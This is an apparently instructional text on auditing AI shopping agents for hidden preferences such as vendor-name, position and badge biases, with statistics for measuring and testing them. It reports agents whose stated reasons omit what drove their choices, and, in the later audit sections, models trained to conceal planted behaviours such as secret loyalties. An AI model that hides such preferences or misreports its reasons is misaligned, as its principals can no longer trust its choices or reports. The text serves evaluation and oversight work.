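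In a test with 4,800 requests to GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, the range included zero in all 36 comparisons. Mini made the best choice for its simulated customer 73 percent of the time and Nano 56 percent, but Mini's greater accuracy did not make its records more informative. Even a program that always chose correctly left every matching comparison unresolved. The amount of data was part of the problem, because the method also allows for sampling error. In a smaller follow-up, the agents also reported which preference their customer had ranked highest, which resolved three of nine comparisons for each model. A simple program that read the stated preferences directly resolved seven of nine.

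An evaluator can report the $4 value of Alder's name in the same way. Suppose the agent counts a damaged delivery as a $200 loss and says it expects Alder's damage rate to be 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points lower than Birch's, depending on how the evaluator asks. The difference in expected damage then explains $1 to $3 of the $4 and leaves the other $1 to $3 unexplained.

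## Measuring preferences in searching and shopping agents

In most of the tests so far, the evaluator decided which offers the agent saw. Suppose the company lets its agent search the web for boxes. The agent writes a query, reads the results, opens some of them and places an order. Nobody has randomised the offers it finds, so Alder's may be cheaper than Birch's or appear higher in the results, and the agent may never open Birch's page.

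If the agent orders only from pages it has opened, a vendor's share of orders is the product of three rates:

$$P(\text{ordered}) = P(\text{appears}) \times P(\text{opened} \mid \text{appears}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{opened}).$$

Suppose an agent orders from Alder and Birch equally often once it has opened their offers, half the time in each case. Alder's offer appears in 90 percent of searches, and the agent opens it 80 percent of the time it appears, so Alder receives 36 orders per 100 searches. Birch's offer appears in 60 percent of searches, and the agent opens it half the time it appears, so Birch receives 15. Alder gets more than twice as many orders because its offer appears and is opened more often.

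A vendor can be missing from the results for reasons unrelated to the agent's preferences. Modern Retail's *The Marketplace Boom* (2025) reported that OpenAI's Shopping Research tool shows information only from websites that allow its browsing agents. According to The Information, many websites treated shopping agents as bots and blocked them.

### Matching items that meet the same requirements

The website study by Song and colleagues measured agents' preferences among search results they had retrieved themselves. Twelve models handled 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for scholarly papers. For each request, a model wrote its own query and received up to ten live search results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. It then chose which results, and how many, to show the user. The models could not open any pages, so the study did not measure how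 agents decide which pages to inspect.

Two results from different sites formed a matched pair if they met exactly the same requirements. A model judged this without seeing site names. On a sample of results, it agreed with human judges about as often as the human judges agreed with each other.

The researchers used the rotated lists to compare the two items in each matched pair at every position. An item won the comparison at a position if the agent selected it when it was there but did not select the other item when that one was there. If the agent selected both or neither, the comparison was a tie. A list of eight results therefore gives eight comparisons for each pair.

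A site's average result depends on its opponents, so a site that mostly competes with unpopular ones will look better than it is. A Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each site a rating *β* and fitting all the ratings together. Song and colleagues used a version that allows ties. When sites *s* and *r* meet, the probabilities that *s* wins, that *r* wins and that they tie are proportional to

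$$e^{\beta_s}, \qquad e^{\beta_r}, \qquad \nu\,e^{(\beta_s+\beta_r)/2},$$

where *ν* describes how common ties are. With the average site's rating set to zero, the preference score of site *s* is its chance of winning against the average site minus its chance of losing:

$$\tau_s = \frac{e^{\beta_s} - 1}{e^{\beta_s} + 1 + \nu\,e^{\beta_s/2}}.$$

A score of +10 points means that, according to the model, the agent selects the site's items 10 percentage points more often than equally suitable items from the average site in the same position. For example, if *ν* is 2 and *β* is 0.40, the site wins about 30 percent of comparisons, loses 20 percent and ties the rest.

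The score depends on both ties and the rating. Without ties, the same rating of 0.40 would give a score of about +20. An agent that often selects nearly everything on the list, or almost nothing, tends to have smaller scores than one that selects only one item from most pairs. This makes scores harder to compare between agents. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had larger scores on average, which could reflect stronger preferences, fewer ties or both.

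A single rating also summarizes a site only roughly. Across pairs of sites, the observed results correlated with the model's predictions at 0.54 to 0.76, depending on the agent and the domain.

### Which sites the agents favoured

The table shows the scores of four of the models, in percentage points, for some of the most frequent sites. Facebook's scores come from the hotel searches.

| Site | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Qwen3.5 27B |
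|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | +11 | +24 | +11 | +20 |
| Amazon | −6 | +16 | +6 | +26 |
| eBay | −18 | +23 | +12 | +1 |
| Booking.com | +11 | +15 | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | −5 | −9 | −6 | −18 |
| Facebook | −52 | −42 | −43 | −46 |
| arXiv | +34 | +28 | +29 | +32 |
| Medium | −24 | −23 | −26 | −24 |

Song and colleagues called a site favoured if its rating was significantly above the average and avoided if it was significantly below, after correcting for the number of sites they tested. A neutral label means only that the evidence was insufficient. For the four most frequent sites in each domain, 12 in all, models favoured or avoided the site in 110 of the 144 combinations of model and site. The median score was +15 for favoured sites and −18 for avoided ones. The models largely agreed. Of the 12 sites, only Amazon and eBay were favoured by some models and avoided by another, GPT-5.4 nano.

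These preferences could outweigh suitability. When an item met one requirement fewer than its rival, agents still chose it 68 percent of the time at the median if it came from a favoured site and its rival from an avoided one. The figure was 19 percent when both sites were neutral, and 2 percent when the worse item came from an avoided site and its rival from a favoured one.

Avoided sites seem to account for much of this effect. In the shopping searches, the median model chose the worse item 35 percent of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better item came from a neutral one. The median was 71 percent when the worse item came from a neutral site and the better item came from an avoided one.

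Some of the avoided sites are not really shops. Of the 20 most frequent sites in the shopping searches, the ones most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram. A video can mention every feature the user asked for without offering anything to buy. The matching did not account for this, so the 68 percent probably overstates how often users lose out. Differences in how the models treated similar businesses are better evidence of a hidden preference. For instance, all 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target.

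The researchers also used the same runs to classify the sites and to count the worse items that won, which could somewhat exaggerate the contrast. An evaluator can avoid this by using half of the requests to classify the sites and the other half to count.

### Hiding and swapping the labels

To measure how much the labels matter, Song and colleagues took search results that the agents had already seen and showed them again to 11 of the models with the web addresses and site names removed. They then restored the addresses, and finally the names in the text. Restoring both raised the scores of favoured sites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models, restoring the addresses alone produced more than 80 percent of the change.

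A second experiment swapped the labels. The agent had to choose between two matched items, one with a favoured site's web address and the other with an avoided site's.

For products, replacing the avoided site's address with the favoured one raised an item's selection rate by 19 (GPT-5.4 nano) to 65 (Llama 4 Maverick) percentage points. Maverick chose an item 82 percent of the time with the favoured address and 18 percent with the avoided one. The effect was 2.5 to 24 points for hotels and 9 to 21 points for papers. It was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 model-domain combinations.

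These effects are larger than the 6-point changes in the first experiment, but their sizes are not comparable because the experiments offered the agent different choices. In the first, the agent could select both items or neither. In the second, it had to pick one of two equally suitable items, so even a weak cue could decide the choice.

### Possible causes and remedies

An agent may favour a site because its items have usually been better. For the 20 sites each model encountered most often, Song and colleagues compared the preference score with the average share of requirements the site's items met. The correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers.

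To test whether training could turn such a pattern into a preference, they trained three small open models on 5,000 pairs of products, rewarding the choice of the better one. They labelled the products with the names of made-up sites, such as Kelto and Varnis, and varied how often one site had the better product. They repeated the experiment with Amazon against eBay, Etsy and AliExpress. The table shows how often the trained models chose that site when both products met the same requirements.

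| How often the site had the better product in training | Made-up site chosen | Amazon chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | About 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% | 49.4–51.0% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

The training rewarded only better products, yet the models learned to favour the site that usually supplied them. This shows that ordinary training can create such a preference, but not that it did so in the commercial models. Training on balanced pairs may be a remedy, since it nearly eliminated the existing preference for Amazon (see the row for 50 percent). This remedy is available only to someone who can train the model, which usually excludes the company that buys the boxes.

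Missing information is another possible cause. In one example, the user wanted a children's clothing set for under $50, and neither listing gave a price. The agent chose the Walmart listing over the eBay one because it expected Walmart to be cheap. This choice reflects a belief about Walmart's prices rather than a preference for the site itself, and that belief should matter less once the agent knows the actual price.

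The researchers tested this on five models by adding the same acceptable price to both products. Every model then chose the favoured site's item less often, but the size of the drop varied widely. The item's share fell from 88 to 59 percent for Tulu 3 8B, but only from 96 to 94 percent for Qwen3.5 27B. Missing prices therefore explain most of Tulu's preference and very little of Qwen's.

Instructions gave mixed results. Telling the models that a site has no relation to a product's price changed the favoured site's share by at most 1.3 points. Telling them that the avoided retailer is usually cheap lowered that share by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption with another that may be false. Showing every vendor's price and damage rate in the results would be safer for the box-buying agent.

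### Position, badges and model updates in ACES

Live search results are hard to randomise, so some researchers build mock stores instead. Allouah and colleagues used one called ACES, which shows the agent eight products with randomised features on a single page. This removes the search and most of the inspection, so any consistent effect of position or a badge must come from the agent's choice.

All three main models favoured the top row but differed on the columns. According to Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers teach, GPT-4.1 favoured the left, Claude Sonnet 4 the centre and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right. A seller therefore can't find one position that is best for all agents. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row could raise its selection rate about fivefold, from 4.5 percent.

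The badges had large effects too. The first two rows of the table show what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time. The other rows show how much the seller could raise the price without losing sales if the product gained the advantage listed in the first column.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen with a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
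| Chosen with an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price rise offset by "Overall Pick" | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Price rise offset by moving from the second row to the first | About 100% | About 100% | 17% |
| Price rise offset by a rating 0.1 higher | About a third | 67% | About a quarter |

The price figures are trade-off rates, but they are percentages because the logit used the logarithm of price. For Claude Sonnet 4, the badge's coefficient was 1.060 and the price coefficient was −1.623, which gives

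$$e^{1.060/1.623} - 1 \approx 92\%.$$

By the same calculation, the "Sponsored" tag affected Claude Sonnet 4 about as much as a 9 percent price rise. Advertising can still benefit the seller, because an advertisement may also move the product to the top row, and the gain from that position is much larger than the loss from the tag.

ACES assigned badges at random, so they carried no information about quality there, but the agents had no way of knowing that.

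The position effect also persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect.

The agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and never bought some of the others. Concentration alone is not evidence of a hidden preference, since every agent should buy the best product if there is one. But it makes a hidden preference more harmful when many people use the same model, because their agents will tend to make the same mistake instead of spreading their mistakes across many products, as shoppers with different tastes would.

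It also makes the market sensitive to updates, such as the Gemini release that shifted purchases between products. Columbia Business School compares such an update to a demand shock.

An evaluator can measure such a shift by adding up the changes in the vendors' shares, ignoring their signs, and dividing by two. If Alder falls from 50 to 30 percent of orders, Birch rises from 30 to 45 and Cedar from 20 to 25, the total change is 40 points, so 20 of every 100 orders have moved to another vendor. Random variation alone makes this figure greater than zero, so the evaluator should first calculate it for two runs of the old version.

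### Not looking and not liking

An agent that never buys from Birch may dislike Birch's offers or may never have read them. Psychologists can separate these possibilities in people with the Mouselab method, which hides the details of each option until the participant clicks on them. The clicks show what the person considered before choosing. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021) traces the method to work by Payne and colleagues in 1988.

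Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University applied the same idea to AI agents with a test environment called Tool-Lab. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment in which eight models chose between coffee products. The models had to request each piece of information separately, such as the price or package weight. In some sessions, each request cost a simulated $10. The goal was either clearly stated as finding the lowest price per unit of weight or worded more vaguely. The table shows how often the models chose the coffee with the lowest unit price, averaged across models.

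| Goal | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

When requests were free, the models usually found the best unit price even if the goal was vague, so a dislike of the better coffee does not easily explain the low figure of 29 percent. A simpler explanation is that the models often didn't request the package weight, which they needed to calculate a unit price. They also often left out the cents, which Tool-Lab stored separately from the dollars. Because that separation is artificial, Wadi and Ma repeated part of the experiment with the price in one field, though models could still omit the weight.

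An agent can have good reason not to look for more information. *Paying to Know* (2026), which discusses how agents could buy product information, treats shopping as a series of decisions in which the agent should stop when the next fact is worth less than it costs. Few shoppers would pay $10 to learn the weight of a bag of coffee. Whether not looking is a mistake depends on whether the cost is real to the principal. When given the specific goal, the models mostly paid for the information, so a clear instruction can make an agent look more carefully.

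Suppose Alder sells 500 boxes for $400 and Birch sells 600 for $420, so each box costs 80 cents from Alder and 70 cents from Birch. An agent that checks only the total price will choose Alder. If the evaluator fits a logit using the price per box, the agent will appear to pay extra for Alder's name. A record of what the agent requested would show that it never learned how many boxes each vendor was offering.

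A hidden preference can affect which pages the agent opens as well as which offers it chooses from the opened pages. Suppose the agent opens every offer from Alder but opens Birch's offers only when they look unusually cheap. The Birch offers it opens will be better than average, so it may order a larger share of them than of the Alder offers it opens. An evaluator who looked only at opened pages could report a preference for Birch, even though the agent had ignored most of Birch's offers.

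A better test uses two versions of the same menu. One shows only names and short descriptions, so the agent has to open pages to learn more. The other shows every detail at once. The evaluator swaps the vendors' names in both. If the name affects orders only in the first version, it influences what the agent reads. If it has a similar effect in both, the agent favours the name even with all the information. Some experiments are designed so that the name can't affect what the agent reads. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, for example, instructed the agent to visit every open tab and collect the information there.

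An agent can also read everything and still choose badly because the information is hard to use. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) presented the same contract in simpler and more complicated ways. Every version disclosed all the fees and led to the same final payment, so only the difficulty of calculating that payment changed. If Birch charges separately for pallets, fuel and delivery, the evaluator can add a version of the menu that states the total. An agent that switches to Birch when shown the total had trouble with the calculation.

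### Simulated shops and records of real use

In a simulated shop, the evaluator can randomise prices, names and positions, and so identify what caused a choice. But the menus are artificial. ACES showed eight products on one page, and Tool-Lab charged for information that real shops provide free. Neither result measures how often the company's own agent chooses badly.

Simulating the customers adds another source of error. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), language models simulated customers using the shopping assistant Rufus. They added a product to the cart in 76 of 80 sessions, but they explored the options more systematically than people did and made different choices. An evaluator who generates requests this way may therefore test the agent on requests that real buyers would not make.

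Records of real use contain the right requests, vendors and prices, but everything varies at once, and many of the recorded attempts are failures. Roberts (2026) reported in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that agents failed nearly half the time when Visa tested them on shopping tasks. If an agent ordered from Alder because it couldn't get through Birch's checkout page, the order is little evidence of what the agent prefers.

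The website study by Song and colleagues lies in between. Its search results were real, but its requests came from research benchmarks, and nobody bought anything. Its scores also start from the list of results, so they would not detect a preference that affected the query. For example, an agent that searched for "Alder cardboard boxes" would have favoured Alder before comparing any results.

The company can combine the two approaches by replaying real decisions. The evaluator takes the results that the agent saw for a past order, swaps the vendors' names, and runs the agent again from that point. Testing a list of eight results in eight rotated orders, with two versions of the names, takes 16 runs, so 200 such lists would take 3,200 runs. The lists are realistic because they come from the company's own purchases, and the names vary independently of the offers.

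The company can also randomise a little in live use. If its software passes the search results to the agent, the software can shuffle them first and record their order. The company can then measure how position affects the agent's actual purchases. Shuffling does little harm unless the search engine's ranking is useful.

### What the agent's log must contain

A company can replay an order only if it saved what the agent saw. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) shows how this works in a simulated shop. Its software records the state of the catalogue and every action the agent takes, so a separate program can reconstruct the shopping cart and check the agent's statements against the catalogue. A company that uses real websites does not control the catalogue, so it has to save copies of it.

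| What to record | What the evaluator can then check |
|---|---|
| The request, the system prompt, the model version and its settings | Whether a change in instructions or an update explains a change in orders |
| Every query the agent wrote | Whether it named a vendor before seeing any offers |
| Every result it received, in order, with the exact text and web address | Which options it saw, and whether position explains the choice |
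| Sites that blocked the agent or failed to load | Whether a vendor was missing for technical reasons |
| Every page it opened and every detail it requested, in order | Whether it had read the offers it rejected |
| The final order, with the price and stock at that moment | What the choice cost the company |
| The reasons it gave | Whether they match what it had actually read |

The offers that the agent did not choose are the ones companies are most likely to leave out of the log. Without them, the evaluator can only give a range for how often the agent chose a worse offer. The log should contain the text of each offer as the agent received it, along with any part that the software cut off, and not just a web address, because prices and descriptions change.

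Ideally, the company would also save the pages the agent did not open. When the evaluator swaps the names and replays the order, the agent may open a page it skipped the first time, and the replay can't continue without a saved copy. With eight results per order, the company would save eight pages instead of two or three.

The evaluator also has to show that a replay changed only what was intended. Song and colleagues stored hashes of the original records and of each item's text, and used them to confirm that the versions they compared differed only in the site labels.

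Even a complete log has no information about vendors that never appeared in the results. To find out whether the agent's queries are excluding Birch, the company can run a neutral search for the same boxes at the same time and save those results with the agent's.

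## Checking the audit and judging its result

Suppose an audit of the box-buying agent finds no effect of the vendor's name. Either the agent has no preference based on the name, or the audit could not detect one. To judge which is more likely, the evaluator can train a known preference into copies of the agent and run the same audit on them.

### Planting a preference

The evaluator should plant preferences of several sizes, mix the altered copies with unaltered ones, and hand them all to a colleague who doesn't know which is which. Here is an invented result for 80 copies, each tested on 2,000 menus:

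| Planted value of Alder's name | Copies in which the audit reported a preference | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 20 | −$0.05 |
| $1 | 10 of 20 | $1.05 |
| $2 | 19 of 20 | $1.90 |
| $4 | 20 of 20 | $3.60 |

This audit would usually detect a preference worth $2 but would miss half of those worth $1, and it seems to understate the size of the largest ones. Twenty copies are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the true rate were only 86 percent, the audit would still detect the preference in all 20 copies about 5 percent of the time.

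Buchanan and Foster used Llama 3.1 8B, whose own estimated risk aversion was 0.0091, for the part of such a check that tests how well an audit measures the size of a preference. For each training menu, they calculated how strongly a model with the target preference should favour one investment, then adjusted the model's weights to bring its scores close to that figure. They then applied their usual estimator to menus not used in training.

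| Target risk aversion | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The estimates miss the targets by 13 and 1.3 percent. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie within the 95 percent intervals, but both fall outside the intervals calculated from their reported standard errors. The errors hardly matter in practice, since they change the extra return the model would require by about 0.01 and 0.05 percentage points for the safe and risky investments compared earlier. Some of the error may also come from the training, which may not have produced exactly the intended preference.

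This was a favourable test, though. The training used the same utility function that the estimator assumes, and penalised position effects and changes caused by adding a third option. The researchers also knew the targets. An agent whose preference arose by accident could be harder to measure.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted more complicated preferences. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary characters, each of whom bought one kind of thing, such as condos or refrigerators. Each character had random weights on five attributes and was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The weights never appeared in the training data. Each model then made 50 new choices for each character, and a logistic regression estimated the weights behind them. These estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and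 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In those checks, the researchers already knew which attributes to measure. An open search is much harder. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit it. An auditing agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs when the auditor could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 percent when it had the best extra tool, which feeds the model many varied openings to continue.

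The auditor's success also depended on how the behaviour was planted. With the best tool, it succeeded in 83 to 87 percent of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations. A detection rate measured on behaviour planted in one way may therefore not hold for a preference that arose in ordinary training.

The evaluator also has to confirm that the agent acquired the planted preference, because if it didn't, an audit that finds nothing is correct. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did.

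Knowing the topic of a hidden preference can make it much easier to find. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to favour Fanta, using only number sequences as training text. Two auditing agents that did not know the topic found the preference in Llama 3.2 3B in 33 and 17 percent of sessions. In Qwen3 4B, the better of the two found it in only 8 percent. That model named Fanta in 82 percent of its answers to direct questions about soft drinks, so an auditor who had thought to ask about them would have noticed the preference.

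Talaei and colleagues then trained a small add-on that made the original model imitate the suspect one. The add-on was too small to copy every difference, so it mainly captured the strongest consistent difference, which made the preference easier to see. Detection in Llama rose to 100 and 67 percent. The method requires the original model and the suspect model's token scores, which a company that rents a closed agent will not have.

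### Asking the agent as a cross-check

A preference is hidden only if the agent does not disclose it, so the evaluator has to examine both the agent's reports and its choices. In separate sessions, Plunkett and colleagues asked their models how heavily they weighed each attribute when choosing for each character. The correlation between these answers and the weights estimated from the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. It was close to zero for the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, so common sense does not explain the result.

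Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. For weights that nobody had planted, it raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Self-reports therefore contain information, but a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70 percent of the variation in the weights unexplained. The questions also listed the five attributes, and nobody had trained these models to conceal anything.

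The reasons a model gives when it makes a choice have similar gaps. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, each model named a hotel and then explained its choice. The attributes the models mentioned correlated at 0.59 to 0.85 with those that affected their choices. But the models responded to list position and the number of reviews without mentioning them, and cited the brand far more often than its tiny effect justified.

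If swapping the vendors' names changes the box-buying agent's orders and the agent never mentions the vendor in its reasons, the preference is hidden. If the agent openly cites Alder's reputation, it has disclosed the preference but still violated its brief. If it claims to favour recycled boxes but its choices show no such preference, the evaluator should check that the audit could have detected one before dismissing the claim.

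### False alarms

An evaluator who tests 40 attributes that have no effect, each at the 5 percent level, will get two false findings on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87.$$

False findings remain a problem even if some of the 40 attributes have real effects. Suppose four attributes matter and the audit has an 80 percent chance of detecting each. On average, it will detect 3.2 of them and report 1.8 false effects, so more than a third of its findings will be wrong.

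Two common corrections use the p-value of each test, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the attribute had no effect. Holm's method limits the chance of making any false finding to 5 percent. The method that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995 controls the false discovery rate, the average proportion of findings that are false. Suppose these are the five smallest p-values among the 40, and the rest are above 0.05:

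| Attribute | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's name | 0.0002 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| First position | 0.0011 | 0.00128 | 0.00250 |
| Uncheckable praise | 0.0030 | 0.00132 | 0.00375 |
| Recycled content | 0.0045 | 0.00135 | 0.00500 |
| Vendor's size | 0.0210 | 0.00139 | 0.00625 |

Holm's method works down the list and stops at the first p-value above its limit, so it reports two attributes. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the last p-value within its limit and reports every attribute down to that row, which gives four. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for deciding what to investigate further. Holm's method is safer when a finding would count as a breach, and the hotel audit used it for its 12 main hypotheses.

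Neither correction helps if the p-values are wrong. A placebo attribute, which should have no effect, can reveal this. The hotel audit assigned 40 neutral hotel names at random and planned a test of whether they mattered. For the boxes, the evaluator could add random order numbers and other meaningless details. If 5 of 20 placebos are significant at the 5 percent level, which would happen by chance only about 0.3 percent of the time, something is probably wrong with the analysis, although language models sometimes do respond to meaningless details. To rule that out, the evaluator can shuffle the recorded order numbers among the menus after the agent has chosen and repeat the analysis. The shuffled numbers cannot have influenced the agent's choices, so any excess of significant results must come from the statistical analysis.

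A likely cause of wrong standard errors is treating repeated answers as independent. Standard errors can also be wrong when the agent always gives the same answer to the same menu. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, studied car insurance prices, where the same customer profile always gets the same quote. The scatter around the fitted line then comes from the regression's poor fit, but the ordinary formula treats it as random noise. In their data from 34 insurers, the ordinary standard errors were wrong by a factor of up to 2.6, sometimes too large and sometimes too small. An evaluator testing an agent at a temperature of zero should likewise use robust standard errors, which treat the menus as the random sample.

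The evaluator should test any attribute that passes the screening in a confirmation run on new menus, with the analysis fixed beforehand. The reported size of the leaning should come from this second run, because screening tends to select overestimates. With 194 menus, for example, the evaluator would report a leaning towards Alder only if the agent picked it at least 111 times, which is 57.2 percent of the menus. If the true share is 55 percent, every run that detects the leaning will exaggerate it.

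### Supporting a claim of no preference

A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the audit was too small. Conversely, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of models' reports about their own processing, points out that with more than 11,000 trials even a trivial effect will be significant.

An equivalence test addresses both problems. The evaluator and the company first agree on a margin, the largest effect in either direction that would not matter. The evaluator then tests whether the effect is below the upper limit and whether it is above the lower one. Both tests pass at the 5 percent level exactly when the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between those limits.

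Suppose the company sets the margin at $2 per order. Huang and Hooker recommend an audit rule with three outcomes, which could work like this for the boxes:

| 90% interval for the value of Alder's name | Outcome |
|---|---|
| −$0.60 to $1.10 | Pass: any effect is smaller than the margin |
| −$0.90 to $2.70 | Insufficient information |
| $3.00 to $5.00 | Fail: the effect is larger than the margin |

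They also put the burden of proof on the firm, so a small, uninformative audit doesn't count as a pass. An interval from $0.20 to $0.90 would pass too, although it excludes zero. The evaluator should still report that effect and describe it as small, because the brief forbids any use of the name.

The hotel audit used a margin of 1.5 percentage points. A visible management response changed a hotel's chance of selection by only 0.1 points, and the test supported the claim that the response made no meaningful difference. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points and also reported results for 3 and 7, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the margin.

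Some studies, such as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, instead report the smallest margin their data would pass. This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that it only rules out effects larger than that margin and does not establish equivalence. If the smallest passing margin for Alder's name were $9, the company would have learned very little.

Equivalence tests need a lot of data. To show that the agent picks Alder between 45 and 55 percent of the time, with an 80 percent chance of success if the true share is exactly 50 percent, the evaluator needs

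$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282) \times 0.5}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 857$$

independent menus. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a similar formula with 0.842 in place of 1.282, but when the true difference is zero that provides only a 60 percent chance of success. The requirement also grows without limit as the true effect approaches the margin. If the agent really picks Alder 52 percent of the time, the evaluator needs about 1,720 menus.

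### Whether the result carries over

A preference measured in one kind of task may not appear in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three open models' answers on 15 choice instruments (ten established and five new) with their behaviour in three games. In the games, a model and a scripted partner contributed to a shared fund, paid to avert a collective loss, or drew on a resource that could run out.

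On the choice instruments, all three models gave the partner's money about as much weight as their own, but in every game they gave the partner's money almost none. They also gave less weight to environmental outcomes in the games. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because the difference persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

The analysis also separates preferences from errors. One source of error is a lapse, in which the agent picks at random regardless of what the options offer. If lapses occur in a share *ε* of choices and the menu has *n* options, the probability of choosing option *i* is

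$$P(i) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}.$$

The full model also allows for short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the previous action.

Ignoring lapses can badly distort a trade-off rate. Suppose the box-buying agent values Alder's name at $4, with coefficients of 0.40 for the name and −0.10 per dollar, but lapses in 10 percent of its choices. If one vendor always charges $40 more than the other, and each is the more expensive one equally often, an ordinary logit would estimate the name's value at only about $1.60. Lapses lead to some orders from the vendor charging $40 more, and the logit can fit those orders only by shrinking both coefficients toward zero. The name's coefficient shrinks by a larger proportion, which lowers the estimate.

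Abels and colleagues also planted preferences by instructing the models to act as people with particular priorities. The estimates correlated with the intended priorities at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 on the choice instruments. Extreme priorities showed more clearly in the estimates than intermediate ones. In the games, intended weights of one third and one half on money both produced estimates of about 0.48. Instructions to care only about the environment produced a weight of 0.98 in the collective-loss game but 0.42 in the shared-resource game. Instructions are an easy way to plant a preference in a closed agent, but the agent may not follow them equally well in every task.

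Models fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as well as assuming that the agent followed its instructions perfectly. So behaviour carried over between games, even though the choice instruments predicted it poorly. The study used one wording for each set of priorities, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a unique separation of preferences from errors.

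If the company's agent also negotiates with vendors, the evaluator should use the $4 estimate to predict what the agent will do in new negotiations and check whether the predictions are correct. Until then, the estimate applies only to placing orders.

### From an estimate to its consequences

A $4 preference for Alder does not cost the company $4 per order. The cost depends on how often the name changes the order and how much more Alder charges when it does. This table uses the same coefficients, without lapses, for offers that differ only in price and vendor:

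| Alder's extra charge | Alder's orders per 100 if the name had no effect | Alder's actual orders per 100 | Extra cost per 100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50.0 | 59.9 | $0 |
| $4 | 40.1 | 50.0 | $39 |
| $10 | 26.9 | 35.4 | $85 |
| $20 | 11.9 | 16.8 | $98 |
| $40 | 1.8 | 2.7 | $34 |

The name changes the most orders when prices are close, but each of those changes costs little. When prices differ by $40, the name changes fewer than one order in 100.

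When Alder is cheaper, the preference saves money because the agent picks the more expensive vendor at random less often. Suppose the prices always differ by $10 and each vendor is cheaper half the time. The preference then costs the company only about 7 cents per order. Birch loses far more, because the preference shifts about 8 orders in 100 to Alder, leaving Birch with 42 instead of 50.

These effects add up when many companies use the same agent. If 1,000 companies each place 500 such orders a year, about 39,000 orders move from Birch to Alder. The effect on the market can therefore be large even when the cost to each company is small, and the evaluator should report both.

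The total depends on which model people use. Across the 12 models in the hotel audit, first place in the list was worth about $12 a night on average, but for one model the advantage was roughly ten times as large. The average would greatly understate the advantage for a hotel whose customers all used that model.

### The audit statement

The evaluator's final report should let the company see what was tested and when the result stops applying. An update can redirect purchases even if the instructions stay the same, so a new model version should always trigger a retest. The evaluator should keep some menus unused for this purpose. For the box-buying agent, an invented statement might read:

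| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Finding | The agent favours Alder's name, which the brief forbids. It pays up to $4.00 more for the same offer from Alder than from Birch (95% interval: $2.90 to $5.20). Its stated reasons never mention the vendor. |
| Consequence | If prices differ by $10 and each vendor is cheaper half the time, about 8 orders in 100 move to Alder (6 to 10), at an average cost of 7 cents per order (4 to 12 cents). |
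| No meaningful effect found | Uncheckable praise: 90% interval of −$0.50 to $1.20, inside the $2 margin set before testing. |
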